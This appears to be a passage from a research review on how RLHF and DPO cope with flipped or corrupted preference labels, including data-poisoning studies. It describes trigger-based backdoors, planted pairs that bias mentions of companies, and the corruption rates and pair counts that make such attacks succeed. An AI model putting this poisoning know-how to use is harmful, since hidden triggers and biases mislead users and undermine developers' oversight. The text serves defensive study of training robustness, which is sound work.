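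Nika and colleagues study added pairs and leave flipped labels to future work. The difference matters because someone who can only flip labels is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset, as Yang and colleagues note.

If there are no other data and the policy must match the target almost exactly, the required numbers of pairs, before rounding, are

$$\text{RLHF: at most } \frac{\lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2}{0.278}, \qquad\quad \text{DPO: } \frac{\lambda\,\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{0.278}.$$

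Here $\omega^\dagger$ denotes the weights of a reward function for which the target policy is optimal, and $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ denote the weights of the target and reference policies. Both training losses include an extra penalty of strength $\lambda$, which applies to large reward weights in RLHF and to distance from the reference weights in DPO. The DPO count grows with the square of the target's distance from the reference policy. Nika and colleagues conclude that the farther away the target is, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference policy compared with RLHF.

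Much of this advantage can come from the scale of the penalty. If the reward and the policy use the same features, the closed-form solution gives $\omega^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. For a target 10 units from the reference policy, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the adversary needs at most 4 pairs against RLHF and 360 against DPO. But the same $\lambda$ penalizes DPO's implicit reward 100 times as strongly, because a one-unit change in the policy weights changes the implicit reward by only 0.1. If we lower DPO's $\lambda$ to 0.01, the two losses become identical and 4 pairs are enough against either method. The standard DPO loss does not include this penalty.

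The comparison is weaker still when the adversary adds pairs to an existing dataset, because the lower limit for DPO subtracts the number of existing pairs. The limit can therefore fall below zero, where it guarantees nothing. With 40,000 existing pairs and $\lambda = 1$, the target would have to be more than about 106 units from the reference policy for the limit to exceed zero. Nika and colleagues argue that an adversary's target is usually far from the reference policy in practice. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect standard DPO to resist flipped labels better than RLHF.

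### How corruption passes through the reward model

The reward model gave little protection against corrupted labels in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. After they corrupted a random 0.5% of the pairs, the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter reward model on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 42%, meaning it preferred the more harmful response more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. Yet the policy did not become clearly harmful until they had corrupted 5% of the pairs. The policy's resistance therefore came from the reinforcement learning stage. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF's general robustness to noisy labels might explain this resistance, but the reward model's sharp drop in accuracy is evidence against this.

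A more likely explanation is that PPO can reinforce a harmful response only if the policy generates one. If 5% of the 42,537 prompts contain the trigger and the policy answers each once per epoch, PPO sees about 2,100 responses to triggered prompts per epoch. A policy that complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 times will probably generate no harmful responses in that epoch, while one that complies once in 100 times will generate about 21. DPO trains on the harmful responses in the dataset even if the policy would almost never generate them.

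This protection depends on stopping PPO before it reaches the optimum. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 makes the harmful answer the more likely one under the optimal policy, even when its initial probability was one in 10,000. The lower threshold that Rando and Tramèr found with two epochs of PPO fits this explanation.

Sanderson and colleagues used a trigger to corrupt randomly chosen pairs in a preference dataset, then used the same data for DPO and for RLHF with a reward model and PPO. With 1.5% of the pairs corrupted, the DPO model gave harmful answers to 92.8% of test prompts containing the trigger, and at 2% it did so for all of them. With RLHF, the share was close to zero even at 5%. This is the best evidence that RLHF can resist corrupted labels better than DPO.

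However, the resistance largely disappeared when they also corrupted the fine-tuning data used before preference training. Only the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, still resisted. The loss of resistance fits the sampling explanation, because the extra corruption makes the policy more likely to write harmful answers, which PPO then reinforces. Rando and Tramèr's policies had also learned from corrupted fine-tuning data, which may have helped their attack succeed at 5%, although they report that the attack works without corrupting that data.

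The PPO and DPO figures in the comparison by Sanderson and colleagues may come from different models. A caption attributes the PPO results to the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but those results show the combined corruption succeeding, while the text says that this model resisted it.

A reward model can also amplify corruption. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs designed to make a model mention a particular company or group, either favorably or unfavorably. These pairs amounted to 1% to 5% of the original dataset and used no trigger. The reward models stayed about 72% accurate on ordinary pairs but scored the planted responses above the original good ones in 80% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the intended sentiment.

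Baumgärtner and colleagues then had the policy generate 32 responses to each prompt and trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. They counted an attack as successful if the share of responses with the intended kind of mention rose to at least 10%. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded, and in ten cases the share had reached 95% or more. The experiment shows that an explicit reward model can pass corruption on to the policy and strengthen it over successive rounds. It can't show which pipeline is more vulnerable, because they did not test PPO or DPO.

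The policy in this experiment had also been fine-tuned on the planted responses, so it produced many responses like them for the reward model to select. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that corrupting the reward model's data alone would probably work only if the policy already produced the intended mentions in more than about 5% of its responses.

When they instead used a reward model trained on clean data to score the corrupted policy's responses, the model seldom chose the planted responses until these were the majority. They therefore suggest using different data sources for fine-tuning and for the reward model. This should also help DPO, because Sanderson and colleagues found that DPO training on clean preference pairs suppressed the harmful behavior learned from corrupted fine-tuning data.

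## Experiments that combine a reward model with direct optimization

RLHF with PPO differs from DPO in three ways at once. It has a separate scoring model. It trains the policy on soft scores, which express how much better one response is than another, while DPO uses hard labels that only name a winner. It also trains on new responses that the policy writes. If one method copes better with wrong labels, a direct comparison can't tell which of these differences is responsible. Hybrid methods can help, because each adds only some of PPO's features to DPO:

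| Method | Separate scoring model | Soft scores | New responses from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | No |
| DPO after relabeling by a reward model | Yes | No | No |
| DPO on labels from a probe | Partly | No | No |
| Filtered DPO | Yes | No | Only for comparison |
| Reward model distillation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward model and PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |

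### Reversing the labels that a reward model contradicts

The simplest hybrid trains a reward model on the preference pairs, reverses every label that contradicts the model's scores, and then runs ordinary DPO. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLTHF* on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. Their reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored the rejected response higher in 25% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 20% of the TL;DR pairs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy with DPO on each version of the labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its responses with the same model's responses before DPO.

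| Dataset | Labels reversed | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 25% | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| TL;DR | 20% | 59.4% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. The gain on HH-RLHF is therefore too large to be sampling error, but the gain on TL;DR could be.

The reward model ranked up to a quarter of its training pairs opposite to their labels, so it had not memorized the labels. Azar and colleagues' argument for explicit reward models depends on this kind of underfitting, but they offered little evidence that it occurs.

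Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong. This is plausible for scattered errors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 40% random flips, reversing the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss would have cut the share of flipped labels to about 18%.

But the higher win rate could also reflect a shift toward the reward model's preferences. The reward model started from a larger, chat-tuned model, so its labels may have trained the policy to write more like that model. The judge was another chat model and may have favored similar responses.

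Reversing labels also makes them more consistent, whether or not they were wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, careful annotators choose the response with the lower reward 25% of the time when the true margin is 1.10. A reward model that has learned this preference will reverse all of those minority labels, making the preference look unanimous. DPO then widens the margin further, which could raise the win rate even if no annotator had made a mistake.

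Later results in the same paper show that the win rate depends on more than label accuracy. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues treated the reversed labels as the truth in the rest of their experiments. In their full method, GPT-4o provides the initial labels, people correct 6% to 7% of them, and the resulting reward model labels the whole dataset. That reward model agreed with the supposed truth on 89.6% of test pairs for HH-RLHF and 88.0% for TL;DR. Models trained with DPO on its labels won 58.1% of comparisons for HH-RLHF and 62.3% for TL;DR, while those trained on the supposedly true labels won 55.7% and 60.2%. They attribute this to the reward model's cleaner training data, but more consistent labels would also explain it.

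One of their ablations tests denoising more directly. Starting from labels by GPT-4o mini, they retrained the reward model for five rounds on a cleaned-up version of its data, with no new human labels. Its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% on HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 75.2% on TL;DR. When people also corrected some labels in each round, it reached 87.7% and 83.7%. Without human corrections, retraining removed few of the errors, probably because GPT-4o mini's mistakes follow patterns that the reward model also learns. Systematic mistakes by human annotators should be just as hard to remove this way.

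Finding suspicious labels does not require a separate reward model. PLC-DPO uses the policy's implicit margins to look for them. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes several other options, including PerpCorrect, which detects and corrects wrong labels by comparing the perplexities of the two responses. The paper's own method learns how much weight to give each pair. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues did not try relabeling with DPO's implicit reward, so their gain might not depend on having a separate reward model.

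### Fitting reward differences instead of labels

Relabeling turns the reward model's scores back into hard labels. Reward model distillation keeps the scores. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024), the policy learns to match the reward model's margin on each pair by minimizing

$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

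where $r$ is the explicit reward and $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit one. The original label does not appear in this loss, so a wrong label can affect the policy only through the reward model, as in RLHF. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the training pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimizes the loss is also the optimal RLHF policy for that reward.

Soft scores can limit the effect of a wrong label that the reward model has learned. In the boiling-point example, suppose the reward model scores 90 °C above 100 °C, but only by 0.2. Relabeling leaves the wrong label in place, and DPO keeps widening the margin as long as training continues. Distillation stops at an implicit margin of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference policy that finds both answers equally likely, the odds of the wrong answer are then only 1.5 to 1. But soft scores also weaken correct preferences with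 small margins, so they help only if the reward model's mistakes tend to have smaller margins than its correct rankings.

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on biased data with no wrong labels. They relabeled the TL;DR pairs with an "oracle" reward model, which they also used to evaluate the policies. In the full dataset, the longer summary won 61% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Every label agreed with the oracle, but a model trained on a skewed selection could learn a misleading rule about length.

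Policies distilled from a reward model trained on the same skewed data scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO when the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs, and they also scored higher when it won in more than 60%. The comparison was fair to DPO because Fisch and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each dataset and selected the model on validation data.

IPO is a special case of distillation in which the labeled winner has a reward of 1 and the loser 0, so comparing the two shows the effect of replacing a fixed target margin with a learned one. A version of DPO with an extra penalty, which also keeps the margin finite, did no better than distillation. Distillation's advantage therefore seems to come from the learned scores and not merely from limiting the margin.

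Another version used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different share of pairs in which the longer summary won, and let the policy match whichever model fit best. It was generally the best method when shorter summaries won more often. But to choose the subsets, the developers had to know that length was the source of the bias. When they used different checkpoints of one reward model instead, they saw no gain.

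The benefit almost disappeared on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where Fisch and colleagues did not skew the selection. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, distillation from one reward model won 65.6% of comparisons with the starting model, and DPO won 64.2%. In a direct comparison, each won 48.2% and the rest were ties. If a reward model smoothed out the errors that human annotators ordinarily make, the distilled policy should have done better. However, the dataset may contain too few errors to show the effect, and Fisch and colleagues did not add any.

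Nath and colleagues combined a reward model's soft scores with the original labels. One part of their loss trains an extra output layer on the policy to predict the reward model's score differences, and another raises the probability of the labeled winner relative to the loser. They trained on two sets of about 10,000 TL;DR pairs each. In the easy set, the annotators were confident and the summaries differed clearly. In the hard set, the annotators were unsure and the summaries were similar.

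If soft scores protect against unreliable labels, the method's lead over DPO should be larger on the hard set. GPT-4o preferred the method's summaries of news articles to DPO's in 79.1% of comparisons after training on the easy set and 79.8% after training on the hard set. The difference is well within sampling error. The large lead must come from something else, such as the different loss or the absence of a reference policy. Hard pairs are not necessarily mislabeled, so the result is only indirect evidence about label noise.

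*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) changes the DPO loss so that a pair with an estimated preference of 95% keeps almost its full weight in the update, while one with 55% has very little. These percentages could come from the votes of several annotators, which would add soft scores to DPO without a scoring model.

A method that tolerates noisy scores may not tolerate flipped labels, however. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025), which trains a policy directly on numerical rewards, added random noise to each reward. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 did little harm, and performance fell gradually as the standard deviation rose to 1.0. If two responses have true rewards that differ by 1, noise of 0.1 almost never reverses their order, and noise of 1.0 reverses it about 24% of the time. Score noise mostly reverses pairs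 with similar true rewards, whereas a random flip can label a terrible response as the winner with the same weight as a correct label.

### Labels from a small probe

A scoring model can also be much smaller than the policy. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. The probe is a single layer that reads a language model's internal activations. It learned from at most 500 labeled pairs and then labeled up to 50,000 more. Its labels matched the original ones for about 58–62% of HH-RLHF pairs, 60–63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 75–80% of pairs from Nectar, another preference dataset.

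They trained five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on these labels with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, and CPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. A language model then compared each policy with one trained by the same method on 50,000 original labels, and with one trained on random labels. The table averages the results over the five models, counting a tie as half a win. A score of 50 means the probe's labels were as useful as the alternative.

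| | Against original labels: HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback | Against random labels: HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31 | 25 | 30 | 52 | 57 | 51 |
| IPO | 62 | 57 | 48 | 54 | 20 | 19 |
| CPO | 39 | 35 | 39 | 53 | 56 | 53 |
| KTO | 43 | 41 | 25 | 74 | 83 | 71 |

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels while DPO degrades. DPO trained on noisy labels did clearly lose to DPO trained on the original labels on every dataset, and on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback it barely beat DPO trained on random labels.

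The evidence for IPO is much weaker than it looks. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO trained on the probe's labels lost heavily to IPO trained on random labels, although it roughly matched IPO trained on the original ones. This suggests that even the original labels helped IPO little. Random labels give IPO conflicting targets, so the policy probably stays close to the starting model, which may have been better than the policies trained on the other labels. Two of the five IPO policies also did worse on HH-RLHF than the model they started from.

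With the smallest model on HH-RLHF, DPO lost 63% of comparisons against the policy trained on original labels. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.4 cut this to 33%, mostly by producing more ties. In two earlier experiments with randomly flipped labels, smoothing made DPO worse. The smallest model was prone to degenerate output, so the new result may not hold for larger models.

The probe was most useful when labels were scarce. With only 500 labeled pairs, training the probe on them worked better than training on them directly with DPO for four of the five models. On HH-RLHF, DPO with 50,000 probe labels performed about as well as DPO with 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. The earlier rule that random flips act like lost data predicts that, at a flip rate of 40%, 50,000 labels are equivalent to 2,000 original ones. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the probe's labels all depend on the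 same 500 examples, so its errors are unlikely to be random.

The scoring model introduces the errors in these experiments, so the results show how well each training method tolerates a poor scorer, not whether a scorer can remove annotators' errors. Galatolo and Beloucif also turned every probe score into a hard label and ran no reinforcement learning, so the policy received no soft scores.

### Filtering pairs and labeling new responses

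Morimura and colleagues found that poor responses harmed DPO more than RLHF, and they proposed filtered DPO to address this. The method uses a reward model trained on the same pairs as the policy. Before each pass through the data, the policy generates one new response to each prompt. If the reward model scores the new response above the chosen response in the dataset, the pair is permanently removed. Ordinary DPO then trains the policy on the remaining pairs.

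With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on mixed-quality data did about as well as ordinary DPO on high-quality data. Morimura and colleagues also tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues, with 75% of the responses replaced by the model's own. Filtering raised the win rate over the starting model from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4o.

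These experiments again used only correct labels, so they didn't test whether filtering removes wrong ones. It might do so in noisy data. If a flipped label marks 90 °C as the better answer and the policy writes 100 °C, an accurate reward model will score the new answer higher and the filter will remove the pair. But the pair will stay if flipped labels have trained the reward model to score 90 °C higher. Filtering also removes correctly labeled pairs once the policy can write something better than the chosen response, so better results from filtering don't by themselves show that it removes label noise.

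In online DPO, the policy writes new pairs of responses during training, and the reward model gives them hard labels. The original labels then affect the policy only through the reward model, which can become less reliable as the policy changes. *D2PO* (2024) found that the accuracy of a reward model on the policy's new responses fell almost to chance during training. Labels from such a model have a flip rate of nearly 50%, even if every label in its training data was correct.

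*D2PO* addresses this by collecting new preferences during training and using them to update the reward model, which then labels further pairs. Methods that received new preferences did much better than those limited to preferences collected beforehand, even when the latter had far more data. But the new preferences also added information, so on-policy sampling alone does not explain the gain. The experiments also included no flipped labels. In the closest result on noise, from Ye and colleagues, DPO policies gained little or nothing from new responses labeled by an unreliable classifier.

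### Which features the experiments isolate

The separate scoring model is the only one of the three features that has been tested by itself. Using it to relabel the data left the rest of DPO unchanged and improved results on HH-RLHF. But the number of wrong labels was unknown, and the reward model was larger than the policy, so it is unclear whether denoising caused the gain.

Experiments have not isolated the effect of soft scores, because distillation introduces them together with a reward model. Fisch and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also running DPO on hard labels from the same reward model. Experiments also have not isolated the effect of on-policy sampling under label noise, which would require comparing distillation with PPO using the same reward model trained on flipped labels.

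A single experiment could test all three effects. Researchers would flip a known share of labels, train one reward model on them, and use it to relabel data for DPO, to distill a policy and to run PPO. Comparing ordinary DPO with relabeling would measure the effect of the separate model, comparing relabeling with distillation would measure that of soft scores, and comparing distillation with PPO would mainly measure that of new responses. Repeating the relabeling with DPO's own implicit reward would show whether the scoring model needs to be separate.
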